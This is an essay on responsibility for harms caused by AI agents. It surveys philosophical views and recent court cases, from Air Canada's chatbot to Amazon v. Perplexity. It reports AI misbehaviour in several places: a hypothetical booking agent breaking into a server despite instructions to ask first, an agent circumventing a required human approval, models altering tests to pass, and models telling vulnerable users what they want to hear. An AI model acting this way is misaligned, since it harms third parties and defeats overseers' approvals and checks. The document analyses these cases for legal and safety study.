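Suppose a delivery robot kills a toddler, and everyone who built and ran it had taken reasonable care. Insurance could pay the parents, but money may not be all they want. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) separates compensation from deserved punishment. He thinks the law can ensure that victims are compensated even when nobody was careless. Punishment is harder because, on the retributive theories he considers, people deserve to suffer for a harm only if they intended it, were recklessly indifferent to it or were grossly negligent. Robots lack the capacities needed to deserve punishment, and their makers often won't have been grossly negligent. As robots cause more harm, then, people will look for someone to punish and find no one who deserves it, a mismatch Danaher calls the retribution gap.

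He cites psychological evidence that people will look for someone to blame. Humans readily see an agent behind things that move. Every society seems to practice punishment, and in experiments people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. Studies by Carlsmith and Darley suggest that people also match the punishment to how bad the act was and how blameworthy the person was, as a retributive theory says they should.

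Danaher predicts that a common desire for retribution will go unsatisfied. He doesn't object to robots or insist that anyone close the gap, and one can accept his prediction while thinking the desire is a bad guide. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) takes that view. It offers a debunking argument, which holds that retributive intuitions come from a source that gives us little reason to trust them. Some of Danaher's evidence looks useful for this argument. If we tend to see agents where there are none, our urge to punish someone after a robot accident may be misguided.

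Even a foolish urge to punish can hurt people. People may punish whoever was nearest, such as a driver who was supposed to be watching the road while the car drove itself. Whether that driver deserves to be punished depends on what we can fairly ask of a human supervisor.

### Machines as junior partners

Nyholm opens with two crashes involving automated cars in 2016 and argues that in such cases we should ask which people are responsible, not whether anyone is. On 14 February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California. No one was hurt, and Google said, "We clearly bear some responsibility". In May, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors hadn't spotted, killing the man in the Tesla. Tesla expressed sympathy for his family but emphasised that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their cars.

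He thinks that worries about gaps come from attributing too independent a kind of agency to machines, and he distinguishes four kinds, each more demanding than the one before:

- Basic agency is pursuing a goal on the basis of representations of the surroundings. A robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has this.
- Principled agency is pursuing a goal within rules, as footballers do when they try to score without fouling anyone.
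- Supervised and deferential agency is principled agency under an authority who can stop the agent or take over, such as a referee.
- Responsible agency adds the ability to understand criticism and to defend one's conduct or change it for reasons.

A self-driving car has the first three within the domain of traffic. It represents the road, follows traffic rules, and defers to the person inside or to the engineers who monitor and update it, but it can't discuss whether it was right to overtake. A small child is in roughly the same position, although her abilities extend to many more domains.

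We can't tell whose project an activity is just from who supervises it. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. But when a parent asks her to rake the leaves and watches to see that she does it properly, Nyholm says, the two are acting together, even if the child does most of the work, because she is serving the parent's goal under the parent's authority. He thinks a self-driving car is like the child raking leaves. The passenger decides to go to the grocery store, designers and lawmakers set the safety goals, and somebody can intervene if the car drives badly.

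Nyholm uses a bank robbery to connect acting together with responsibility. An adult initiates a robbery with a child. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and is ready to give orders. We hold the adult responsible. Similarly, Nyholm holds a person responsible for a car on autopilot if they are supervising it and would take over when necessary, as Tesla did. If the company monitors the car and keeps changing its software to suit its own judgement of good driving, as in the Google case, he holds the company mainly responsible. Officers are responsible for military robots whose goals they set, and the designers who adjust the robots to the officers' wishes may be too. A robot that appeared out of nowhere and joined a battle might create a real responsibility gap, but people build actual robots and send them to the battlefield.

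The robbery makes blame look easier to assign than it is, because the adult would be a wrongdoer even if his plan went perfectly. There is nothing wrong with going out for groceries, so the leaf-raking child is a better comparison. Suppose she swings the rake and breaks a neighbour's window. To decide whether her father is to blame, we would want to know whether he was paying attention, whether she had done this sort of thing before, and whether she was old enough for a rake that size. The fact that raking the leaves was his idea doesn't settle the question.

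"Supervision" also covers two different things here. A person with a hand near the wheel may be able to prevent a crash as it develops, while engineers who update the software can only make later crashes less likely. The same ambiguity arose with Alice's agent, which somebody could have changed beforehand but nobody could have stopped at midnight.

Even a person sitting in the car may be a supervisor in name only. Nyholm himself reports an argument by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin that crashes with automated cars will be so rare that we can't fairly expect passengers to stay alert enough to prevent them. They would make all users share the responsibility through a tax or compulsory insurance. An older disaster gives some support to the worry about attention. In 1988, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American cruiser Vincennes, which had an automated defence system called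 Aegis, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. Two nearby warships had identified the plane correctly, but their captains didn't dispute the cruiser's reading because they thought its sophisticated system gave it information they lacked.

Sparrow expected the problem to get worse in war. Battles would become too fast for people to approve each shot, enemies would attack the radio links between weapons and their operators, and armies that insisted on human approval would lose to those that didn't. A pilot with the final say may also depend entirely on a computer to identify hostile planes.

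Nyholm could accept all this and blame whoever set up the supervision badly. He says it is imperative to build cars and weapons that people can control and at least stop. If a company sells a car that only an inhumanly attentive driver could supervise, it can't escape responsibility by declaring the driver in charge. This seems right, but it makes responsibility depend much less on supervising the system than on designing and selling it carefully. Nyholm's account is also explicitly about machines that people can control or update, and he allows that responsibility gaps might appear with other machines.

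For machines within those limits, he proposes some questions for finding the people who are most responsible. In the case of a car, they are roughly these:

- Under whose supervision and control is it driving?
- Who can start it, take over or stop it?
- Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
- Who is in the best position to monitor what it does on the road?
- Who understands how it works, at least in outline?

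He would also consider who owns the car and what roles people have. In Alice's story, several answers probably point to Company Y, which assembled the agent and could monitor and stop it more easily than a sleeping customer could. But the question about preferences has no good answer, because nobody wanted a booking assistant that breaks into servers.

### Or just instruments?

The philosopher Sebastian Köhler agrees that self-driving cars have supervised agency and accepts Nyholm's verdicts about who is responsible, but he denies that the cars are anyone's partners. When two people go for a walk together, they do something that two strangers who happen to be walking side by side don't. Philosophers generally think the difference is a shared intention, and on some accounts machines can't have one. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who act together take on obligations to one another, which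 only moral agents can do. John Searle treats intentions of the form "we intend" as a basic biological phenomenon.

Michael Bratman's account is more favourable to machines. Roughly, each party must intend that they act together, and that they do so through both parties' intentions and compatible plans, and all this must be common knowledge. But Köhler argues that a car can take you home without any of this. You intend to use the car to get home, and the car aims to reach the address, but neither of you needs to intend that you drive there together. Adding a chain of command doesn't help, because subordinates in a shared project still need to intend that the group carries it out.

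Köhler thinks we can explain responsibility more simply by saying that people use the machine as an instrument. An instrument can be an agent. People use horses to travel and dogs to find drugs, and there are familiar standards for doing so. Someone who trains attack dogs must train them well enough for the job, make sure their handlers can control them, and warn of the dangers. A handler must protect bystanders and avoid situations where the risk is too great. In Köhler's view, makers and users of AI have similar but stricter duties, since they have more control over a machine than people have over a dog. If everyone meets these standards and someone still gets hurt, it was an accident.

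In ordinary cases, it makes little difference which of them is right. A driver who ignores the car's warnings, or a company that skips its safety tests, is to blame either way. It matters more when nobody is supervising. Suppose a handler leaves a trained guard dog loose in a yard and goes to bed, and the dog bites a lost child. Nobody was directing the dog then, so it is hard to describe the bite as something the handler and the dog did together. But we can still ask whether the handler was careless to leave the dog there. Köhler discusses only supervised systems, but his standards of care extend more naturally to an AI agent that works overnight unsupervised.

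Nyholm and Köhler might also disagree about whether someone who was careful is responsible when harm happens anyway. Partners in a project sometimes answer for what another partner does, so on Nyholm's account there is at least a case for holding the senior partner responsible even if he was careful. On Köhler's account, a careful user of a well-made instrument has done nothing wrong. That seems fairer to the user, but it leaves the victim with nobody to blame, which was the original worry about responsibility gaps.

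Köhler says this leaves no more of a gap than any other accident does. He is probably right about a single harm, and even Matthias holds no one responsible when the ordinary rover falls into its hole. But Sparrow objected to a kind of machine that regularly leaves no one responsible. If a product kills thousands of people a year, it is still reasonable to ask who decided that this many deaths were acceptable, even if no one is to blame for any single death.

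The instrument account supports the extension view less than its resemblance to the tool version suggests. Köhler's standards only determine when someone was careless with an instrument. They don't make everything the instrument does the user's own act.

### Too many people to blame

A car with one supervisor is a fairly simple case. Nyholm admits that responsibility is harder to assign when the passenger picks the destination and the company determines how the car gets there, and he doesn't try to settle who is most responsible. Roos de Jong thinks the responsibility gap returns in such cases. A car might crash on its way to the grocery store when one person could have stopped it, another could have updated its software, a third was best placed to monitor it, and its driving style suited a fourth. Each of Nyholm's questions then has a different person as its answer, and he gives no rule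 for weighing the answers.

Unlike the adult and the child in the bank, who have a common plan, the passenger and the programmers may have no shared plan and different interests, and several separate organisations may have contributed to the software. De Jong adds that even if we found all of these people and gave each a share of the blame, the total might not match the harm.

This difficulty is older than machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who was responsible for what. Its classic example in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports.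 One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. The investigators Leveson and Turner concluded that it was hard to blame a single person, because any one person's mistake might not have been fatal without the others.

Sometimes we don't know who did what, and better records would help. At other times we do know, and each contribution still looks too small. Say a tester skipped one repeat test, a writer left a warning vague, a manager set a tight deadline, and a patient died. If each of them was slightly at fault, each deserves slight blame. De Jong is right that this may feel like too little for a death. But perhaps nobody did anything terrible, and the sense that a lot of blame must be assigned comes from the wish to punish that Danaher describes. The manager would deserve more blame if they had known that the test was the only thing keeping patients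 safe.

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, makes the stronger claim that the responsibility gap from new AI systems is just one of two older problems, depending on what sort of agent we take AI to be. In a 2024 summary of the argument, Llorca Albareda distinguishes three possibilities. If AI systems are moral agents that can bear responsibility, we should understand them as parts of a responsible collective, much as people sometimes hold a company responsible rather than any one employee. If they are moral agents without responsibility, or not moral agents at all, the gap is the problem of many hands. Llorca Albareda still thinks AI adds something to the old problems, because it gives people new things to be responsible for, such as huge databases and the criteria used in training, and because AI systems are more numerous and widespread than other technologies.

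This fits a good deal of what goes wrong in practice. Many organisations contribute to a modern AI product, and when many people are each partly responsible, it is easy to conclude that no one is. But many hands can't explain every case. Imagine that one woman collects the data, trains a robot by herself in a garage, and sends it out to shovel snow for her neighbours. It learns an odd new way to clear ice and injures someone. Matthias's puzzle remains, because she couldn't have predicted what the robot would do. Tracing contributions won't help, since they were all hers. To answer the puzzle, we have to ask whether she took a reasonable risk, as with the randomising device.

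Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, go further and deny that we can attribute responsibility to separate actors, human or digital. They think humans and machines produce responsible action jointly, in what they call co-agency. Their example is a boy named Noah, whose pandemic handwashing has turned into a compulsion. They put the case together from current observations in child psychiatry. Noah's family can join a study of a wristband that measures his skin conductance and heart rate variability. It alerts him when his stress rises so that he can use what he learned in therapy. His therapists have to rely on data processing they only partly understand, the researchers want to know whether the band works, and his father worries that Noah will come to depend on it.

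The idea of co-agency captures how little each participant knows about what the others are doing. Before anything goes wrong, it gives everyone a reason to coordinate, and Kropp and Renner rightly worry that responsibility fragments when they don't. It is less helpful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the band kept misreading Noah's stress and he got worse. If responsibility belonged to no one in particular, everyone involved would have the same excuse, including a manufacturer who knew that the sensor was unreliable. Kropp and Renner may not want this result, since they separately hold accountable whoever must answer for the consequences. But then we have to find that person, and co-agency gives us no way to do so.

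Matthias now looks at organisations too. The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, along with the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule". His lift example was about whether a manufacturer could have predicted a single half-hour failure. But a company also decides which suppliers to use, what records to keep, and whether anyone on duty has the authority to switch a system off. If it arranges things so that nobody can stop an agent or find out afterwards what it did, the company has partly caused the resulting confusion, which therefore does little to excuse it.

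## How existing law assigns an AI system's acts to people

Courts often decide who must pay for a machine's mistake without deciding whether anyone deserves blame for it. Sometimes they treat the output as something a person or company did, such as making a statement or agreeing to a contract, and only these rulings support the extension view. In other cases they order someone to pay because they were careless, sold a defective product or promised to cover the loss, and it hardly matters whose act the output was.

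### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* recounts that this answer was wrong and linked to a page that contradicted it. The airline refused the discount. According to Business Law Today, it admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada’s remarkable denial of liability* reports that he asked for $880 and that the airline replied he hadn't followed the proper procedure.

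Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* reports that Air Canada argued it wasn't liable for misinformation from an agent, servant or representative, including a chatbot. The tribunal said that "in effect" this made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that a remarkable submission. Air Canada is now notorious for claiming that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, though the phrase was the tribunal's. The tribunal considered the chatbot just part of the website and found the airline responsible for what its website told people, whether on an ordinary page or through a chatbot.

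Nobody at Air Canada wanted customers to get this answer, but the tribunal still treated it as the airline's statement. It was enough that the airline had put the chatbot on its site for customers to consult. The tribunal would presumably have treated a misprint on the fares page in much the same way. A company can therefore make a statement, in the legal sense, that expresses no one's purpose. The ruling supports the extension view's conclusion that an AI system's acts should be assigned to people, but not the usual reason for it, which is that those acts carry out someone's purpose.

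Because Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, he also had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, and that he had relied on it and lost money. The tribunal found in February 2024 that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". It awarded him $650.88, which Mondaq's *Airline Ordered to Compensate a BC Man* describes as essentially the difference between what he paid and the bereavement fare. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have escaped liability for a rare wrong answer, even though the answer would still have counted as the airline's own statement.

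### A trade at 250 times the market price

The reasoning in Quoine v B2C2, a 2020 case in Singapore, is closer to the extension view. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and failed to update security credentials, which cut its system off from outside market prices. An algorithm belonging to B2C2, a firm that traded on the exchange, then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. A contract can fail if one party makes a mistake and the other knows about it when they make the deal. But no person at B2C2 had agreed to these trades, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

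As IMDA's working group recounts, the majority looked at the state of mind of B2C2's programmer when writing the program. The programmer hadn't known of any such mistake, so the trades stood. The minority would have asked whether every reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have thought it a gross error.

The majority treated a program's deals as the firm's own and took the relevant state of mind to be that of the programmer when they wrote the program. That makes sense for a program that always responds to the same inputs in the same way, because the programmer has in effect decided in advance what it will do. An agent built on a language model may make choices its programmer never contemplated, and IMDA's group thought it was unsettled whether the ruling extends to such agents.

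Extending the test of what the programmer knew could let companies benefit from ignorance. Suppose a shop lists a $1,000 laptop for $10 by mistake, and a company's AI purchasing agent orders fifty. If an employee had spotted the error and placed the same order, the company might well have to give the laptops back. If a court looked only at what the agent's programmer knew months earlier, the company might keep them. The minority's test avoids this result because it doesn't require that a person behind the order knew about the mistake. But the group also worried that firms would find it harder to rely on a contract if judges could undo it whenever they thought the outcome commercially unreasonable.

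### Agents in the legal sense

When a broker buys shares for a client, the purchase binds the client under agency law, the rules that let one person (the agent) act for another (the principal). An article on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, gives the definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. Both parties must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An AI system isn't a legal person and can't consent to this, so an "AI agent" is not an agent in the legal sense. IMDA's group briefly considered using agency rules anyway, then chose to focus on contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence).

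Courts could borrow agency law's rules about authority to decide when a machine's acts count as its owner's. A principal can give an agent actual authority expressly, for example through an instruction or a permission setting, or by implication, for example by repeatedly letting it do a certain kind of task. Apparent authority arises when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. A business that puts an AI agent on its website invites that belief. Someone who never gave permission can also ratify an act afterwards by knowingly accepting its benefits.

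Alice's booking assistant had actual authority to sign her up for a class. It had no actual authority to break into a server, because she had told it to ask before doing anything high-impact and had never let it do anything similar. The cloud provider can't rely on apparent authority either, because it never believed that Alice had approved the attack. If Alice woke up, read how the assistant had got her details and went to the class anyway, the provider could argue that she had ratified the break-in by accepting its benefit. It seems harsh to make her answer for a cyberattack because she went to a class, but she would at least have chosen to go knowing the facts.

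These tests are close to the purpose condition. An act within the agent's authority is one the principal asked for or later accepted, so it is fair to call it the principal's own.

In Mobley v. Workday, an American court applied the idea of agency to a company that supplied AI tools. Employers used Workday's tools to screen job applicants, and the court allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. According to Mondaq's article, this means that an AI vendor can be directly liable, as well as the business that deploys the system. The ruling did not establish that Workday discriminated against anyone or that its software was an agent. Because Workday is a legal person that can agree to screen applicants for employers, the court could use the ordinary concept of agency without deciding whether software can have a principal.

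### Whose visit to Amazon?

On 4 August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided Amazon v. Perplexity, the most direct ruling so far on whether an AI agent's act belongs to its user. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025.

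Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The federal act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and obtains information from it, and a company that suffers enough damage can sue under it. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney thought the question was close but ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. Yona explains in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* that she reasoned that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

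The appeal depended on how the assistant works. Comet runs on the customer's computer. When a customer asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. Perplexity argued that none of its computers had entered Amazon's, and that any intention to enter belonged to the customer who made the request. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers were not passive, because they directed every step.

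The judges agreed with Perplexity and lifted the order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes their conclusion that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers", with the assistant's help. They reasoned that the assistant couldn't be the one accessing the computers, because "whoever" means a person. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the judges as writing, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person".

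The appeals court's position is very nearly the tool version of the extension view. But the judges were interpreting a statute, not describing human action in general. The statute's words define both a crime and a ground for suing, and courts resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The judges feared that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in. They also wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does.

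The result also depended heavily on which computer connected to Amazon. Ropes & Gray warns AI companies that a court might rule differently if an AI system's own servers contact a website directly. If Perplexity moved the browser from a customer's laptop to its own data centre, a court might attribute the access to Perplexity instead of the customer, even though the customer's request and everyone's purposes had not changed.

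The parties have kept fighting over such details. On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request to reconsider (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month, Amazon claimed that Perplexity had told the appeals court something its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). At a hearing in November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). The judge then cut some of Amazon's amended claims but let it proceed with those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026).

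In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman compares the ruling with a copyright case about Cablevision's remote video-recording service, in which the court decided that customers made the copies because they pressed the button. That decision fits Calderonio's view. Goldman also asks what happens to customers if Perplexity is not liable. If the shopper is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon may have claims against the shopper, and the judges noted that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. The risk of being sued may make people less willing to treat an agent's acts as the user's.

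### A break-in that nobody intended

Comet's customers wanted to visit Amazon, whereas Alice never wanted anyone to break into a server. The paper by IMDA's group leaves out criminal law, but suppose the same break-in happened in California and the cloud provider tried to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Unlike a shopping trip, the break-in is plainly hacking, which the statute exists to prevent.

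The provider would first have to identify who gained the unauthorised access. The assistant doesn't qualify, because it isn't a person. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Alice is a natural candidate, because she was the user and the assistant was her tool. But the statute also requires that the access be intentional, and no one intended the unauthorised access. Alice intended only for the assistant to open her own document through the link she had given it, which she was entitled to do.

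Company Y doesn't fit any better. It sold an assistant for tasks like restaurant bookings, and its terms forbade illegal uses. Its servers may have connected directly to the provider's. That would strengthen the argument that the company accessed them, but it wouldn't show that anyone there meant to. Perplexity's argument that the intention belongs to the customer doesn't help, because it applies only when the customer has that intention.

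So an act that would probably be a crime if a person did it may not be one when an agent does it without being told to. It would be unjust to convict Alice of hacking when she had told her software to check with her first. A hacker who releases a program to break into whatever computers it can find has no such excuse, since he intends the break-ins even if he doesn't know which computers the program will reach. A user who tells an agent to get data "by any means" and ignores warnings about what it might do falls somewhere in between, and prosecutors would have to prove what she intended.

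The result is less satisfactory for the cloud provider, which can't sue under the act because a civil claim, like punishing Alice, requires intentional access. To get compensation, it would have to rely on rules that apply even if no one intended the break-in.

### Paying for carelessness

Negligence is the obvious claim for the cloud provider to bring. The provider has to show that someone owed it a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss that wasn't too remote. It doesn't have to show that the break-in was anybody's act. IMDA's group applied these requirements to Alice's case under Singapore law and found difficulties with each.

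A duty of care requires both foreseeable damage and a close enough relationship between the parties. Company Y may have had no dealings with this cloud provider, and if it owed the provider a duty anyway, it might owe one to everyone. But firms like Company Y intend people to use their products at scale and often have to fix security flaws after release, which is some reason to think they should consider outsiders.

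To decide whether anyone was careless, the group looked at what each party controlled. The developer and Company Y were responsible for training and testing. The group thought the developer could also warn other firms about known weaknesses, such as how often the model fails to ask for confirmation. Another firm supplied the software that carries out the model's clicks and typing in a browser. That software worked as intended, so its maker could be called careless only for not having it block certain actions or websites.

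The group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", which seems right for an assistant sold to the general public. She probably met that standard by repeating her instruction with each task. A court might also reduce the cloud provider's compensation if its security had been poor. The group assumed that the provider had taken industry-standard precautions, but asked whether companies whose systems AI agents visit should now guard against agents specifically.

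Causation may be hard to prove. If the assistant's chain of thought is accurate, a better-worded instruction from Alice might not have prevented the break-in, in which case her wording didn't cause it. If the chain of thought is inaccurate, the victims would have to look for the cause in training data, system logs and proprietary code that they can't easily get. Some members thought courts could handle this, as they handle other technical disputes. Others thought a claimant might find it nearly impossible to show what went wrong inside a system that learns.

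The victims must also show that the type of harm was foreseeable, but not that anyone could have foreseen how it happened. A company that deploys a trading agent should expect financial losses. It can't escape liability just because the agent caused them by stealing from other users' accounts, which nobody expected, rather than by making bad trades. This rule weakens unpredictability as an excuse and partly answers Matthias's worry about machines that learn.

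Whether the victims' harm in Alice's case was foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes it. "Financial loss" is foreseeable from almost any assistant with access to a credit card. "Identity theft suffered by strangers after a cyberattack" sounds much less likely to follow from booking a class, and some of the group thought the break-in was an abnormal escalation from everyday tasks. There is no exact legal rule for choosing between the two descriptions.

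What counts as foreseeable also changes as people learn more about AI agents. One member of the group described an agent that fixed a bug in a company's code but needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval. After enough incidents like this, including the intrusions by AI agents that became public in 2026, a company will struggle to claim that nobody could have expected an agent to bypass an instruction to wait. Victims of an early accident may therefore get no compensation for the same kind of harm that later victims are compensated for.

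Under California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Mondaq's article. The statute forbids this argument without declaring it false, so it doesn't necessarily endorse the extension view. The assistant may well have acted autonomously in any sense a philosopher would recognise, but Company Y couldn't use that fact to avoid paying. The provider would still have to prove its case, and Company Y could dispute, for example, whether the harm was foreseeable.

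### Defective products and burst reservoirs

Product liability could make the victims' case easier, because a maker can be liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. An assistant that breaks into a server after its owner told it to ask first sounds defective in the ordinary sense of the word.

In practice, proving a defect can require some of the same arguments as proving negligence. In design-defect cases, American courts are likely to ask whether a safer design was feasible. A claimant might argue that Company Y should have made the assistant wait for a person's approval before high-stakes actions. Company Y could answer that an assistant that keeps stopping for permission isn't much use at night. Claimants can also argue that the maker failed to warn of a risk. Company Y did warn that its agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions," but a customer could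 learn very little from that about what to look out for. Product liability law developed around physical goods, so American courts still have to work out how far it applies to software agents.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive deals with part of this question by making defects in AI systems a ground for liability if the systems reach the EU market or enter service after 9 December 2026. IMDA's group contrasted this with Singapore, where product liability covers only narrow categories, such as consumer goods that fail safety standards, and doesn't cover losses from AI. So the strangers' chances of compensation may depend on where they live. Even a broad rule about defective products may not cover everything they lost, since such rules traditionally concern injury and property damage, and the strangers lost money through identity theft.

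The group also discussed an older rule, from the English case Rylands v Fletcher (1868), that makes people liable even when they are not at fault. Water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine, and the court made the reservoir's owner pay. The rule applies when someone brings onto their land a dangerous thing that doesn't naturally belong there, and it escapes and does damage. Some members found this a useful analogy for an AI agent that behaves unexpectedly, but others were reluctant to class AI agents as dangerous things.

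A reservoir is obviously dangerous, and its owner knows what will happen if the wall gives way, but Alice's assistant was a product for making dinner reservations. The analogy would fit an agent that someone had deliberately given hacking tools much better. The analogy also supports only a duty to pay.

### What the customer signs

A clause in Company Y's terms of use makes Alice responsible for what the agent does. If she accepted the terms, Company Y could argue that she had agreed to bear the consequences of the break-in.

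Such a clause moves a loss from one party to another. A car rental contract might make the customer pay for hail damage, but the customer didn't cause the hail by signing it. Alice's agreement might likewise oblige her to pay, but it wouldn't make the break-in any more her act. The agreement also isn't evidence of what she could have prevented, and the party that wrote it had more control over the assistant than she did.

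The clause also can't stop the cloud provider or the strangers from suing, because they never agreed to it. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act and Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act limit disclaimers in certain cases. IMDA's group worried that if every firm in the chain disclaimed responsibility, the risk would end up with the user, who is usually least able to understand or avoid it. The group had not settled when a disclaimer should stop working. A sensible starting rule would be that a company can't disclaim a risk by mentioning it when the customer has no practical way to reduce it.

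Businesses that buy AI agents have more room to negotiate. A buyer can ask the vendor to cover losses from unauthorised actions. The vendor may instead cap its own liability or require the buyer to keep a person supervising the agent. According to Mondaq's article, courts are likely to look closely at a disclaimer by a firm that designed or controlled the agent in practice.

AI agents also make it less clear when someone has entered a contract. Suppose an agent is buying Alice a train ticket and clicks "I accept" on a page of terms that she never sees. If the click was hers, she has agreed to the terms; otherwise, the railway has sold a ticket without the conditions it relies on. Mondaq's article treats it as unsettled whether a consumer in this position had notice of the terms and gave informed consent. The extension view suggests that the click was Alice's because she sent the agent to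 buy the ticket. This is plausible for standard conditions that any traveller would expect, but much less so for a clause that signs her up to a yearly subscription.

A contract can also restore some of the control that people lose when an agent acts quickly. IMDA's group imagined a company whose agents buy goods all week while a person reviews the purchases only at the end. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within that week. The reviewer could then reject a purchase before it became final, and any purchase that passed the review could much more plausibly be called the company's own decision. This works only for acts that people can undo, so it wouldn't help with a data leak.

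## How a system comes to pursue goals its developers did not set

A court can make Company Y pay for the break-in without knowing why a booking assistant attacked a server, but anyone who holds the extension view has to explain the attack. Popa holds that any goal an AI system adopts is a means to a goal people gave it. Whether she is right depends on how training shapes a system's goals.

### Training by score

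Developers train a language model to behave as they want rather than writing out its behaviour as a list of rules. In the first stage, pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a large network until it is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the network on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Many also use reinforcement learning, which consists of many rounds. In each round, the model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the network to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

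The algorithm reinforces attempts that score well, regardless of why they did. Similarly, a teacher who sees only the marks will praise a pupil who copied the answers as much as one who can do long division.

"The goal" of a system can mean three things, and these can differ. The intended goal is what the developers want. The training objective is the score that training rewards. The learned goal is what the trained system pursues. Developers may choose an objective that leaves out part of what they want, and even if the objective is perfect, the system may learn to pursue something else that happened to earn the same score.

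A system can fail without pursuing a different goal from the one its developers set. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, describes a chess program that loses to mediocre opponents. The program has the goal its designer intended, which is to win, but it plays badly. Systems that are good at doing something nobody wanted are harder to reconcile with the view that AI decisions are extensions of human action.

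### When the score leaves something out

Suppose a company wants a chatbot to give good advice, and rewards it when users are satisfied. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 open models in roughly this way, using a separate language model to simulate the users' feedback. Half of the simulated users gave high scores for good advice, while the other half preferred short-sighted approval. The prompts contained cues to which kind of user was asking.

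The models learned to treat the two groups differently. When an aspiring fashion model asked one of them about smoking to stay thin, it replied that the user would "be a fool not to try". When a cautious new parent asked the same AI about smoking to cope with stress, it suggested talking to a healthcare provider.

The models didn't have to give harmful advice to score well, because they could also earn high rewards safely, for example with a better tone. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when the prompt cast the model as a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84, on a scale from −1 to 1), but more when it was a general-purpose adviser (+0.81). So a developer can't count on a more capable model to avoid harm that the score doesn't penalize.

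Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming. It is common in programming, where automatic tests usually provide the score. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family trained on the same programming tasks. One copy's grader didn't notice when the model altered the tests, and by the end of training that copy was cheating about 80% of the time. The other copy had a stricter grader and hardly ever tried to cheat.

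METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the newest models on the market often raised their scores by changing the tests or scoring code, or by finding an existing solution that the grader used to check their work. METR had first tried the tasks on people and AI agents to make sure the instructions were clear.

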